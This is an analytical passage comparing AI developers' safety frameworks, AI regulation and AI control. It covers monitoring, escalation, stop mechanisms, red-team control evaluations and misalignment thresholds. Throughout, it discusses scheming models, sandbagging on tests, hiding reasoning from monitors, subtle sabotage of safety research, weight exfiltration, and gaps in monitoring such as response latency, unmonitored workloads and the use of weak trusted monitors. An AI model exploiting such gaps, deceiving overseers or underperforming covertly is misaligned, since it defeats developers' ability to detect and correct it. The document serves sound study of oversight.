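| Known chemical and biological weapons | Keep protections at least as strong as the present ones, including filters, access rules and security controls | A strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause catastrophe, through the product or through stolen weights |
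| Novel chemical and biological weapons | Extend those protections to more uses, and advise policymakers on detecting and responding to specific threats | The same argument for well-resourced groups, probably with security near the fourth of RAND's five levels |
| Misaligned models in high-stakes settings | Publish the models' capabilities and propensities, the company's monitoring practices and the overall risk | A strong argument that the models will not carry out sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe irreversibly and substantially more likely |
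| Automated AI research | Pursue ambitious security research, log and analyse all critical AI development, assess alignment and submit to external review | A strong argument covering users backed by leading states, the company's own insiders up to the chief executive, and the models themselves |

For known weapons, Anthropic's own plans are close to its recommendations for the industry. It already has protections and expects to keep meeting the recommendation. For automated research the two are far apart, so its promise is weakest for the most capable models. Anthropic recommends that developers be able to argue that even a leading state could not steal the weights and use them for a catastrophe, but its own plan is to explore how such security might be achieved.

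Anthropic also began publishing a Frontier Safety Roadmap, which lists goals for security, alignment, safeguards and policy. It calls these public goals rather than hard commitments. It says it will grade its own progress and try not to weaken a goal merely because it has missed it. Anthropic thinks earlier versions of the policy worked partly as a "forcing function" that made different teams finish difficult safety work by a certain point. A roadmap can keep some of that pressure, but Anthropic does not have to delay a model if it misses a goal.

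Anthropic still makes two promises to delay, and both depend on its competitors. They apply only to "highly capable" models, those that cross the threshold for automated AI research. The first applies if Anthropic has or will soon have such a model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It will then delay development and deployment until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. The second applies if Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument. It will then delay until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs.

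There is a large gap between these cases. Suppose Anthropic and two rivals all have highly capable models, and one rival has good safeguards while the other has poor ones. Anthropic has no lead, and not all its competitors are careful, so neither promise applies, even though the new policy was written for close races like this one. Under version 2.2, uncertainty about a model was a reason to apply stronger safeguards. Under version 3, Anthropic uses its "best judgment" when it is uncertain about rivals, and it expects that it will often lack the information to tell which case applies.

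In April 2026 Anthropic added that it might pause in other circumstances and would "strongly consider" doing so to make its models safer. It later decided to postpone pre-training for its next model, which shows that it meant this. Transformer's article on the February rewrite was right that Anthropic had given up most of its promise to pause, but the headline, "The end of voluntary pauses", turned out to be wrong.

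### Whether one developer should pause alone

Anthropic attributes the rewrite to a collective-action problem, in which each party acting well on its own may achieve little or even make things worse. It argues that if a careful developer stops while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research and influence policy.

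If, hypothetically, three developers each have a 1% chance per year of causing a catastrophe, the total risk is about 3%. If one of them pauses and nothing else changes, the total falls to about 2%. But if its customers and researchers move to the other two, who then race harder and each reach a 1.6% chance, the total rises to about 3.2%. In this example, the pause reduces the total only if the other developers' risk rises by less than about half.

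Nobody has a good estimate of that increase. A company that paused briefly would probably lose few customers or researchers, while one that paused for two years might lose its place at the frontier. The argument is therefore stronger against an open-ended promise to stop than against a promise to wait a few months for a particular safeguard. Every developer can also make the same argument. If all three companies decide that pausing alone would achieve nothing, none pauses and the risk stays at 3%, even if all would prefer to stop together. Anthropic recognises this and says the best solution is probably for third parties to judge the safety arguments of all frontier developers.

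Holden Karnofsky, who had described if-then commitments for the Carnegie Endowment before joining Anthropic, argued for the change inside the company and defended it in public. He pointed out that Anthropic had always been able to revise its policy and had warned that it might if other developers did not make similar commitments. Zvi Mowshowitz credited Anthropic with announcing the change openly, but thought the company had broken promises people had relied on and made future trust and coordination harder.

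The old text partly supports Karnofsky. In a footnote to version 2.2, Anthropic said it might lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent measures, and so posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic would then acknowledge the overall risk and press the American government to regulate. But it did not invoke this exception in February 2026. Instead, it changed the general rule in advance, writing that the situation it feared, in which it paused while less careful developers went ahead, "has not yet arisen". A reader of the 2025 policy could have expected an emergency exception but might not have expected Anthropic to drop the rule itself.

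Mowshowitz's point about coordination also bears on the collective-action argument. Companies that might stop together need to be able to trust each other's promises. If a developer withdraws a promise before anyone has tested it, its rivals have less reason to rely on the next one. But a promise that a company would abandon under pressure is not worth much either, and it is better to know that beforehand.

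### Clauses about rivals

OpenAI has kept its requirements, but in its post on the 2025 framework it said that it might adjust them if another frontier developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first confirm that the risk had really changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly and judge that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its own safeguards more protective than that developer's.

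The last condition requires OpenAI to be more protective than its least careful competitor, which is a weak requirement. If a rival released a dangerous model with no safeguards, almost any safeguards from OpenAI would satisfy it. The condition about overall risk is therefore the main constraint, and OpenAI judges for itself whether it has met that condition.

Google also avoided a firm commitment in its February 2025 framework, describing its safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry and saying that its own adoption of them might depend on whether others adopted them too.

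These clauses make more sense for misuse than for misalignment. A terrorist who can get the same help from a rival's unprotected model gains little from OpenAI's, so strong filters at OpenAI may prevent few attacks. The same reasoning fails for a model that sabotages the company using it, because another developer's misaligned model doesn't make OpenAI's any less harmful. A developer that relaxed its internal monitoring because a rival had none would add a second risk to the first. A company could still argue that slowing down would reduce its influence, but that argument is about losing a race and needs its own evidence.

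OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it would rewrite the Preparedness Framework, and it may yet change its clause in the new version. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the company was also introducing alignment and security safeguards earlier in development and strengthening its monitoring throughout. OpenAI had apparently not published the new version by mid-November. It still used the label "Critical" for GPT-6 Cyber that month, though the safety reviews in its November account of managing frontier risk could become part of a new framework.

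### How the frameworks score

Stelling, Murray and colleagues graded twelve companies' published frameworks against 65 criteria, which they based on risk management principles from industries where accidents can kill many people. The criteria covered how a company identifies risks, analyses and evaluates them, treats them, and governs the whole process.

The twelve frameworks scored between 8% and 35%. The researchers calculated that a company would score 52% if it adopted the best existing practice from these frameworks on every criterion. So companies could improve a great deal by copying each other, but they would still fall well short of what the researchers expect of a dangerous industry.

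Nearly all the companies had the same main gaps. They did not state in numbers how much risk they would tolerate, did not specify the capabilities at which they would pause development, and did not search systematically for risks nobody had yet identified. Of these gaps, the lack of pause thresholds matters most for if-then commitments, because a company can define the trigger in detail but leave its response so vague that nobody could show it had broken the commitment.

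The study is a limited guide to safety because it grades documents, so a careless company with a well-written framework may score higher than a careful one with a short framework. Some criteria may also require more precision than anyone can yet supply. An aircraft manufacturer can estimate the chance of an engine failure from millions of flights, but an AI developer has no comparable record for catastrophes. The grades also predate Anthropic's rewrite, which removed some of the firmest language about pausing in any of the frameworks.

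### What the law makes enforceable

California's Senate Bill 53 turns some of these promises into legal duties. If a large developer breaks the framework it publishes under the law, the state's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation. The developer may change its framework but must publish any material change, and the reasons for it, within 30 days. It must also report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days.

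The law enforces whatever the developer chose to promise. It does not set a capability threshold, prescribe a safeguard or require a pause. This gives companies a reason to promise less in the document the law enforces, and both Anthropic and OpenAI keep that document separate from their main policy. Anthropic calls its Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary and addresses the Californian requirements in a separate compliance framework. When OpenAI (2026) announced its Frontier Governance Framework, it said its Preparedness Framework includes internal practices that go beyond current legal requirements. Failing to follow one of those practices would not necessarily break the law.

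The separate documents can also be broader than the voluntary ones. OpenAI's governance framework covers harmful manipulation and loss of control, which have no thresholds of their own in the Preparedness Framework. Signatories of the EU's Code of Practice must assess both risks.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, follows the Californian law closely but gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident. The legislature first passed a stronger version, which would have forbidden developers to deploy a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Later amendments removed this ban, which would have applied regardless of a company's own promises.

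The EU's code comes closest to a binding if-then commitment. Signatories agree to go ahead with developing, selling or using a model only if they have determined that its systemic risks are acceptable. The code is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The Act places legal duties on providers of the most capable general-purpose models, who can be fined up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Companies still set their own standard of acceptable risk, but must justify it to a regulator.

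The laws differ most on internal use. California requires a developer's framework to cover catastrophic risks from internal use of its models, including the risk that a model gets around oversight, and developers must regularly send the state summaries of their assessments of those risks. The European duties cover a model's whole life, including development, but they apply to models that a company places on the EU market. California's reporting duty covers a model like the internal-only one in Anthropic's August Risk Report. It is much less clear whether the European rules do, and neither law would require Anthropic to get permission before using the model.

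## What AI control is and what it assumes

Neither California nor the EU requires a developer to get permission before using a model internally, so the main protection at that stage is whatever safeguards the developer has chosen. AI control sets a standard for those safeguards.

Redwood Research's *The case for ensuring that powerful AIs are controlled* gives the usual definition of control. A developer has a model under control if its safety measures would prevent unacceptably bad outcomes even if the model were misaligned and intentionally tried to subvert them. Redwood, whose researchers started control as a research programme, is mainly worried about scheming, in which a model hides its misalignment and acts to improve its chances of eventually seizing power. Under this definition, a scheming model can be under control, and a well-meaning model can be uncontrolled if the safety measures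 would not have stopped it had it been hostile.

The *GDM AI Control Roadmap* uses the term more narrowly, applying it to agents working at large scale inside Google DeepMind and to safeguards outside the model itself. It treats some agents as "untrusted" and assumes they have goals such as copying their own weights out of the company. Models incapable of dangerous adversarial reasoning count as "trusted", and the company can use them to help monitor the untrusted ones.

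### How control differs from other safeguards

Alignment training is meant to change a model's goals, while control limits what the model can do regardless of its goals. If a developer uses both, a scheming model can cause a catastrophe only if both have failed. The two overlap when a developer changes its training to make monitoring work better. In September 2026, for instance, OpenAI advised developers not to let the automated graders used in training see a model's step-by-step reasoning, as The Indian Express reported in *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. The purpose is to stop models from learning to hide their reasoning from monitors.

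A model is already inside the company, using access the company gave it, so it is more like an employee who might be a spy than an outside intruder. Rohin Shah, who leads safety and alignment work at Google DeepMind, said in Fortune's *Google DeepMind unveils plan to protect itself from its own rogue AI* (2026) that his team borrows a lot from protection against malicious employees. AI control also has a large overlap with ordinary security. Of the measures OpenAI took for Astra in August, stronger encryption of the weights also protects against thieves, while restricted network access makes it harder for the model to reach anything outside.

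Filters against harmful users target a person rather than the model, but the same filter can guard against both. Suppose a customer's coding agent starts attacking another company's servers. An automatic block can stop the attack whether the customer ordered it or the model began it unprompted, but the developer's next step should depend on which happened. The developer can ban a malicious customer, but a model that attacks unprompted may also do so while working for any other customer.

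### What the measures are for

Developers limit access so that a model can do less damage before anyone notices. They can give an agent only the permissions it needs for its task, or keep it off the internet. Google DeepMind plans to extend an agent's permissions step by step as it verifies the agent's behaviour, according to The Decoder's *Google Deepmind treats its own AI agents like rogue employees*.

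Monitoring is meant to catch harmful actions in time, and escalation is meant to send suspicious ones to someone who can judge them. People cannot carefully check everything that thousands of agents do, so developers check all the activity with automated systems that use little compute, then pass a small part of it to systems that use more, and finally to staff.

Auditing lets investigators find out afterwards what a model did, including anything the monitors missed. The records have to be reliable, so OpenAI recommends storing agents' transcripts in a form that nobody can alter.

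Code review stops a harmful change before it takes effect. It matters a great deal at a company like Anthropic, where Claude writes most of the code. But Redwood warns that simply asking an untrusted model whether an action is safe gives almost no protection against scheming, so a developer needs a reviewer it has some independent reason to trust.

Being able to stop a run limits the damage once someone notices a problem. OpenAI built a system called Control Room for this. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reported that Control Room can stop a research workload from producing more output within 35 seconds of an order. It is built into the infrastructure that runs the models, so researchers do not have to add a shutdown mechanism to each experiment.

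These measures depend on each other. In August 2026 OpenAI set a target of issuing an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring system detecting concerning activity. For the most urgent alerts, staff then had another 30 minutes to establish that it was a false alarm, and were expected to pause the activity if they could not. A dangerous run could therefore continue for about an hour even if everyone met these targets. Shah told Fortune that AI agents might act far faster, and on a larger scale, than one rogue employee. What a model could do in that hour depends mostly on the access it had at the start.

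OpenAI has sometimes been much faster than its target. In a real case in September, its monitoring flagged a breach within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*.

### What control cost OpenAI

In August OpenAI estimated that monitoring added roughly 20% to the inference compute (the computing power used to run models) being monitored, though the figure varied substantially between workloads. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* pointed out that the company did not disclose how much of its total compute it monitors, so outsiders cannot calculate how much compute monitoring adds overall. If OpenAI monitored half of its inference, for example, monitoring would add 10% to its total inference compute.

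The delays may have mattered more. OpenAI wrote that meeting its new security standards had "incurred great cost and delays to frontier research". Engineers had to review paused workloads one at a time to decide which could resume, and many of Astra's were still paused in mid-August. OpenAI moved safety and alignment work to the new environments first, which reduced the harm to the research it most needed.

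These figures come from a company that was adding safeguards in a hurry after a serious incident. A company that built safeguards in from the beginning might lose less time but would still have to pay for monitoring for as long as it used the models.

### The argument for using a model that may be misaligned

The case for control has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Developers cannot yet establish that a model is aligned.
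2. Adversarial testing can put a bound on the harm the model could do under a given set of safeguards.
3. The bound holds in real use.
4. So a developer can use the model even if it is misaligned.

Redwood bases the first premise on the weakness of propensity tests, which a scheming model could pass by behaving well while observed. Developers still have not solved this problem. In November 2026 OpenAI wrote that it could not yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm during research. Kai Chen, its head of alignment research, had said in September that the industry had not solved "alignment and monitoring" well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed (quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents*). Chen's statement supports the first premise but complicates the rest of the argument, because monitoring is one of control's main tools.

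Redwood argues that a developer can treat its model as a possible spy without believing that it is scheming. Companies that are serious about security assume that some of their employees are compromised, because they can't make sure that none are, and design their systems accordingly. Treating every capable model this way could seem excessive, since most of the problems Google DeepMind flagged when it analysed a million coding tasks came from overzealous agents rather than malicious ones. But limits on access also reduce the damage an overzealous agent can do. This is a good reason to have controls, though it doesn't establish how much a developer should spend on them.

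A developer must also decide which models to distrust. Without a research breakthrough, the only way Redwood knows to confidently rule out scheming is to show that a model is not capable enough to scheme. Control therefore starts from the argument that the weaker models that help with monitoring lack this capability. The line is hard to draw because, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), experts do not agree on which combination or level of abilities would let a system bring about a loss of control. A model that sandbagged well enough on the relevant tests could also end up among the trusted monitors.

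### Putting a bound on the harm

To test its safeguards, a developer asks a "red team", people playing the attacker, to work out how a hostile model might cause an unacceptable outcome. The team then trains the actual model to attempt it and estimates how likely the attempt is to succeed. Redwood calls this a control evaluation and describes it as a generalisation of the dangerous-capability evaluation. It measures what a model could do with the developer's safeguards in place, and an ordinary capability test is the case where there are no safeguards.

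This is easier than testing for alignment because the developer only has to find out what the model can do, not what its motives are. But if the model could think of an attack that the red team missed, or hid its abilities during the test, the developer would underestimate the danger.

Redwood replies that the red team has large advantages. It can take months, use AI systems to help, and learn from each failed attempt, while a model may be caught after one failure and knows less about the safeguards. OpenAI now has teams of its strongest models continuously test its containment, so the testers are less likely to be weaker than the model they are supposed to represent. This testing helps less if those models secretly hold back.

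Redwood estimates that if a control evaluation puts the chance of catastrophe from a scheming model below 1%, the real chance is probably more like 5% to 20%, because the evaluation may be flawed. This is an informed guess with no record of past cases behind it. If a developer thinks there is a 10% chance that its model is scheming, and a 1% chance of catastrophe if it is, the overall risk is 0.1%. With Redwood's range, the overall risk is 0.5% to 2%, which is five to twenty times as high.

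### From the test to real use

A bound established in a test applies only to the safeguards the developer tested. In practice, staff add tools and permissions, some workloads run outside the monitoring system, and people can be slow to respond to alerts. OpenAI had misalignment monitors before July 2026, but Diario TI's *OpenAI* reported that they were not active in the cyber evaluations where the Hugging Face incident began.

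Redwood answers that developers can keep testing and repairing the safeguards they use, on their actual models and tasks. It compares this to how Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange, protects enormous sums from people with strong incentives to steal them. Coinbase's attackers can try repeatedly, whereas a model whose attempt is detected may not get another chance. Redwood still thinks controlling AI is probably harder overall.

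OpenAI has since extended its monitoring to all internal deployments that use tools. That closes a large gap, but to rely on a control evaluation, a developer has to show that its safeguards still match the ones it tested.

Redwood also counts it as a success if the developer catches the model before it causes a catastrophe. This makes the bound easier to meet, since the safeguards don't have to prevent every bad action. The standard suits a model that tries to break out of a company's systems better than one that slightly distorts safety research for a year. An investigator can recognise a breakout attempt, but the company might never detect the distorted research, because a weak experiment or an overlooked result may look like ordinary human error.

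### Whether to use the model anyway

The conclusion that a developer can use a model "even if it is misaligned" covers two very different situations. The developer may be using control as a precaution, without knowing whether the model is scheming, or it may have found out that the model is scheming and kept using it.

OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* says that if a future model's risks became unacceptable, the company might deploy it in constrained environments, limit it to trusted users, or release only the tools the model had developed. Most readers would probably think this is about misuse. *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, a critical commentary, includes a more worrying interpretation, in which OpenAI reserves the right to keep using models internally when they are actively scheming against it.

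Redwood's case for control is mainly about the period before a developer first catches a model trying to cause harm. Redwood expects that discovery to make a shutdown much more likely, because the developer would then have clear evidence of a serious problem. This prediction about the company's behavior could be wrong if the model were valuable and the controls had just worked.

The higher risk is another reason to stop. In the example above, the overall risk was low largely because the developer put the chance of scheming at only 10%. Once the developer knows that the model is scheming, the risk rises to the full 5% to 20%. Control is much more convincing as a precaution against possible scheming than as a reason to keep using a model known to be hostile.

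### Stronger models and less readable reasoning

Control depends on people and trusted models being able to judge what an untrusted model is doing. They don't automatically get better at this when a developer trains a stronger model. If the untrusted model gets too far ahead of them, a weak monitor will either approve work it doesn't understand or refer so much of it to staff that they can't keep up. Suppose agents take 100,000 actions a day and the monitor refers 0.1% of them, which gives staff 100 cases to examine. If the monitor becomes unsure about 5%, staff have 5,000 cases, and the company must hire many more reviewers, slow the agents down or check less carefully.

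Redwood accepts that control will eventually fail for this reason, or become too expensive to use. It is most worried about models far better than people at hacking, persuasion or manipulating scientific results. To meet this standard, a model must be able to do things that a team of people could not do even with months of work and good tools. Astra's cyber results show that models are quickly improving at hacking, one of the abilities that could defeat control, but they do not establish that Astra meets this standard, because skilled people also find unknown flaws in hardened software.

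Monitoring also depends heavily on a model's chain of thought, the step-by-step reasoning it writes before acting. OpenAI uses "monitorability" to mean how reliably monitors can detect mistakes or unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions. A model is easier to monitor if it writes down its intention to cheat. Early evidence was encouraging. In March 2026, The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* reported that most models tested could rarely steer their reasoning when told to. By September, however, OpenAI doubted that it could reliably catch Astra if the model covertly underperformed.

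Control would still be possible if AI agents' reasoning became less readable. Google DeepMind thinks that losing access to this reasoning would put it in a position closer to monitoring human insiders, with some advantages. Companies manage employees without reading their thoughts, but they also rely on people working at human speed. A developer that could see only its agents' actions would have less warning and might have to give them much less access.

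### The time control could gain

Proponents claim that control can work over a limited range of capability that includes some very useful models. Redwood expects developers to build models that could greatly speed up safety research, but would be very dangerous without safeguards, before they build models that nobody can control. Developers could use the controllable models to find better ways of aligning their successors.

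Redwood gives an example of why a developer might not need a stronger model for a while. Suppose that making all earlier research obsolete would take 30 years without AI, and that setting up the safeguards takes three months. A model that speeds up research 30-fold would finish in a year, or a year and three months including the setup. A model that speeds it up 3,000-fold would finish in a few days, but the safeguards would still take three months, so the far more dangerous model would save about a year.

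The thirtyfold figure is hypothetical, and the example assumes that people can trust the research. If the model might be scheming, they have to check its safety work for sabotage, which could take up much of the time saved.

The time available also depends on how fast developers move. Redwood thought a few leading companies might have one to three years before others created serious risks. But it warned that a company building stronger models as fast as possible could go from very useful models to uncontrollable ones in less than a year. Such a company would have little time to find something better than control unless it slowed down.

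## How safety frameworks write misalignment into their thresholds

A developer that relies on AI control has to decide which of its models need it. Google, Anthropic and OpenAI have each tried to build that decision into a safety framework. Google has described its misalignment threshold in three ways since February 2025, and Anthropic has replaced one rule with another. OpenAI has no threshold for misalignment, but it has safeguards against misalignment that depend on its thresholds for other dangers.

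Capability thresholds are poorly suited to misalignment. A developer setting a misuse threshold can assume that some users have bad intentions, because a few among millions probably will. It can't make a similar assumption about the model's aims, because all copies of a model come from the same training. A tendency to sabotage could be present in every copy or in none, and a capability test can't distinguish between these cases.

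The risk from a model also depends on how a company uses it. For example, staff might use a model to summarise published papers, which they then read themselves, while another team has the same model write the code that trains its successor, and nobody reads every line. The model has the same abilities and aims in both jobs, but it could do far more lasting damage by writing the training code. A threshold based only on ability doesn't account for this difference.

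### Google's levels for stealth and awareness

In February 2025, Google added a section to version 2.0 of its framework on "deceptive alignment", its term for the risk that AI systems deliberately undermine human control. Google took no position on how likely this was. It also removed an older category for autonomy, because the new section covered most of the serious risk in that category.

Google set two critical levels for "instrumental reasoning", which is roughly the ability to work out steps towards a goal. A model reached Level 1 if its reasoning gave it enough situational awareness and stealth to become a danger to human control. Situational awareness means working out and using relevant facts about the setting in which the model runs, and stealth means getting around basic oversight. At this level, Google planned to have an automated monitor read the model's chain of thought in high-stakes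 uses. A model reached Level 2 if Google could no longer rule out the danger even with monitoring. Google had no safeguard for Level 2, though research was in progress.

The section drew directly on AI control. Google expected developers to argue that a model was safe enough to deploy "even if the model were trying to meaningfully undermine human control". They could argue that the model was below Level 1 and so incapable of doing this. Otherwise, they could argue that their monitoring would catch any attempt, using a control evaluation, the adversarial test of safeguards that Redwood proposed, as evidence. If neither argument worked, the model counted as Level 2.

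Level 2 therefore depended on the monitor as well as the model. Suppose a monitor catches 95 of 100 staged sabotage attempts by one model, and Google considers that adequate. The same monitor catches only 60 of 100 attempts by a stronger successor, so the successor is at Level 2. If Google then builds a monitor that catches 95, the successor drops to Level 1 without any change to the model. This makes sense as a test of whether the safeguards work, but it means that nobody can say in advance what abilities would take a model to Level 2.

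In September 2025, Google kept both levels in version 3.0 but called the whole section "illustrative only" and removed the passage on control evaluations. It now described monitoring at Level 1 as "one possible mitigation" that it might apply in high-stakes internal deployments, whereas in February it had called such monitoring an effective mitigation. Google set no conditions for accepting the risk and left misalignment out of the risk domains it formally assessed, explaining that its approach was still at an early stage.

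The same version tightened the rules for models capable of AI research, so Google had not simply lost interest in controlling its models. In February, Google had treated research ability as a misuse risk and required an approved safety case only before general release. In September, it recognised that models able to speed up AI research might also be better at undermining human control. It therefore also required an approved safety case before large-scale internal deployment, and that case had to consider misalignment. Suitable safeguards included monitoring, auditing, alignment training and limits on what the model could do. These firmer protections against misalignment applied only to models that had reached a high level of research ability.

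In April 2026, Google merged the sections on AI research and misalignment in version 3.1 of its framework. It replaced the two illustrative levels with a single Stealth and Situational Awareness level, which is close to the old Level 1. A model reaches this level if, "absent additional mitigations, we cannot rule out the model significantly undermining human control". The level is Tracked rather than Critical, so Google associates it with significant rather than severe harm.

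The words "cannot rule out" make this threshold unusually cautious. A model can reach it partly because the evidence is poor, without Google having to show that the model could undermine the company's control. Google must then periodically assess the remaining misalignment risk, and can consider the model's tendencies, its abilities and the company's defences.

### Google's two ways to accept the risk

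Google can accept a model at this level if it judges either that its safeguards have reduced the remaining risk of significant harm to an acceptable level, or that the model is "very unlikely to possess the propensities" that such harm would require. In both cases, it must also consider the security around the model adequate. The requirement covers external deployment and high-risk internal deployment, such as using the model to build the company's security infrastructure or automate AI research, but not further development.

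If Google relies on safeguards, it can assume the worst about the model's aims, as AI control does. The other option, relying on the model's propensity, requires Google to trust its evidence that the model would not try to cause harm, and Google may then use the model without adding any safeguard.

Evidence of propensity is hardest to trust for models at this level, because the situational awareness and stealth that define the level could also help a model behave well during a test. Google could reduce the problem by studying records of real work, where a model has less reason to think it is being tested. The evidence would still be more convincing for a model with little situational awareness, but such a model would not have reached the level.

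Google can rely on propensity only to a limited extent. At its critical levels for AI research, it must judge that its safeguards have made the risk of severe harm acceptable, and evidence of good tendencies can support that judgement but can't replace it. It must also produce a safety case, which isn't required at the Tracked level. The Tracked level's lighter rule is easier to defend if the possible harm is limited. But that level applies when Google can't rule out a significant loss of human control, and it is hard to be confident that the resulting harm would be less than severe.

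### Anthropic's threshold for access and reliance

Anthropic's threshold for "misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings" depends on how a model is used as well as what it can do. A model meets the threshold only if people rely heavily on it, it has extensive access to sensitive assets, and it has a moderate capacity to pursue goals on its own and hide what it is doing. Together, these conditions must make it plausible that the model could carry out sabotage that greatly and permanently raises the chance of a later global catastrophe.

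The name is slightly misleading, because a model can cross this threshold without being misaligned if it has enough access and ability. Anthropic asks what the model could do "if directed toward this goal", whether somebody directed it on purpose or by accident. Like the definition of control, the threshold doesn't depend on the model's real aims.

Anthropic is mainly thinking of AI companies for now, but expects the threshold to matter later in government and other high-stakes settings. A model used heavily inside an AI company might influence how the company trains and deploys its successors, or alter the evidence staff use to judge whether those successors are safe. Even a model that could not build a weapon could be dangerous if it made a small change to a safety test that let a much more dangerous model pass.

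A model can also cross this threshold without further training if more teams let it change their code. A company could miss this because it normally evaluates new models, whereas access can grow through many small decisions that nobody reviews together. Anthropic also gives no figures for what counts as heavy reliance, extensive access or moderate capacity.

Anthropic recommends that any developer with such a model make a strong argument that it will not carry out this kind of sabotage. At first, when the risk is only just plausible, the argument can be simple and rest mostly on what the model is unable to do. As the risk becomes harder to dismiss, Anthropic expects the argument to combine several kinds of evidence:

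- Internal restrictions and code review leave the model few opportunities for sabotage.
- Capability tests show that it cannot carry out irreversible sabotage.
- The company monitors or restricts how the model behaves and how staff use it.
- Other evidence shows that the model has no tendency to deceive, manipulate or sabotage its users.

Anthropic adds that irreversible sabotage would generally have to go unnoticed, so the inability argument depends partly on control. If engineers review every change carefully, a model needs much more skill to do damage that nobody finds in time. Better review can therefore make the inability argument hold for longer, and the argument can fail without any improvement in the model if the company cuts back on review.

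For its own models at this threshold, Anthropic plans only to report on the risk, in Risk Reports that it publishes every three to six months. If it finds between reports that a model already in internal use could pose misalignment risks well beyond those it has analysed publicly, it has 30 days to publish an analysis, so staff may be using the model for weeks before outsiders learn about the risk. However, once Anthropic has described a safeguard in a Risk Report, it must follow that description or report noteworthy changes, which gives outsiders much more to check than a vague promise to monitor models would.

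### The research threshold Anthropic gave up

Until February 2026, Anthropic required an affirmative case about misaligned goals for any model that could do the work of an entry-level researcher. When it narrowed its security standard in May 2025, Anthropic explained that the danger at this threshold generally came from AI systems committing sabotage inside the company rather than from stolen weights.

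Research ability was a reasonable proxy for the danger, since a company will probably give a capable research model access to its research. But a company might keep an excellent research model isolated while it runs tests, or give a mediocre model wide access because it is cheap and fast. The old threshold would cover the isolated model and could miss the mediocre one.

The current threshold describes the danger better than the old one did, but it triggers a weaker requirement. Anthropic now has to produce a report, whereas before it had to make an affirmative case. A policy combining the new threshold with the old requirement would have been stronger than either version.

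### OpenAI's safeguards without a threshold

OpenAI's 2025 framework lists separate safeguards against malicious users and against a model that causes harm on its own, whether because it is misaligned or because an adversary has subverted it. The framework's capability thresholds determine when OpenAI needs these safeguards.

Among OpenAI's High thresholds, only the cybersecurity threshold requires safeguards against misalignment, and only before large-scale internal deployment. The High threshold for AI self-improvement requires strong security controls but doesn't mention misalignment. OpenAI says its approach at the Critical level must withstand both malicious people and misaligned models, but its examples of suitable safeguards are all for the High level.

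In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, Stein-Perlman welcomed the attention to misalignment during internal deployment, because the previous framework contained only one sentence on alignment. But he criticised the new framework because only cyber ability triggers the safeguards. His criticism is strongest for AI self-improvement, because a model useful enough to reach High in that category would assist every researcher and have many opportunities for sabotage.

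OpenAI partly fills the gap with its research categories, which are dangers it studies without setting thresholds for them. "Undermining Safeguards" covers a model's ability and tendency to weaken the protections around it, for instance through deception or by colluding with the models that oversee it. If OpenAI finds this in a model that is High or Critical in any tracked area, its case for the safeguards must still hold. For a model that can carry out a High-level threat over a long period without human direction, OpenAI lists a report on misalignment safeguards as a potential response. This would also apply in any tracked area, including self-improvement.

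Both responses apply only if OpenAI has found that the model is High or Critical in at least one capability. Its rule on sandbagging, which requires better elicitation or a cautious upper bound on the model's score, is therefore important. A model that hid its cyber ability could avoid the High designation, and the framework would then not require OpenAI to add safeguards against misalignment.

Where OpenAI does need these safeguards, it has to cover every plausible known route to severe harm with at least one of five claims. OpenAI can claim any of the following:

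- The model can't act autonomously.
- It applies human values reliably in new situations.
- It reliably follows instructions that rule out the harm.
- Human and AI oversight will detect and prevent the harm.
- The system's design and permissions leave the model no means of causing it.

The claims about oversight and system design essentially describe control. To test oversight, OpenAI suggests that its red team train or play an adversarial agent and check that the monitors catch it, which is very similar to the control evaluations in Google's version 2.0. But because a single claim can be enough, OpenAI could also rely on the model's good values alone to guard against some route to harm, which a developer practising control would never do. OpenAI describes all these safeguards and tests as examples and says that many of the techniques need further research.

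By late 2026, OpenAI's practice went well beyond this text, since its monitoring of internal tool use no longer depended on a model's cyber level. When OpenAI designated Astra Critical, its announcement covered alignment and monitoring as well as abuse by users. The planned rewrite of the framework could turn these practices into requirements for every model.

### One invented model under all three frameworks

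Suppose a company has a coding model called Quill. It is poor at biology and can't attack reasonably well-defended networks. It writes half the code for the company's training runs and monitoring systems, often working for hours without direction. Researchers find it useful but correct it too often to compare it with a strong mid-career engineer, and AI progress hasn't noticeably sped up. In tests, Quill works out a good deal about its setting and sometimes gets around simple oversight. Alignment tests have found nothing alarming, and the company has no plans to sell it.

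Under Google's framework, Quill would probably reach only the Stealth and Situational Awareness level. Its work on training and monitoring code would be a high-risk internal deployment. Before allowing it, the company would have to find the remaining risk acceptable, either because of its safeguards or because Quill very probably lacked harmful tendencies. The company would not need a safety case, and it could keep training Quill whether or not it found the risk acceptable. It is somewhat unclear when anyone would check whether Quill had reached the level, because Google ties its full capability assessment to a model's first external deployment, which Quill will never have. However, Google also says it monitors models throughout their life.

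Under Anthropic's policy, Quill would probably cross the misalignment threshold because of its access, the company's reliance on it and its moderate ability to avoid oversight. If the risk went significantly beyond what the company had reported before, it would have to describe Quill and its safeguards in a Risk Report, but it could start using Quill without waiting for the report. The old research rule would have required an affirmative case only if Quill could do an entry-level researcher's job or the company couldn't show that Quill was far enough from being able to do it.

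OpenAI's framework includes important agents that are used only inside the company, so it would cover Quill if Quill were a substantial advance on earlier models. But Quill would be below High in every tracked area, so the framework would not require safeguards against misalignment. In practice, OpenAI would still monitor Quill because it uses tools.

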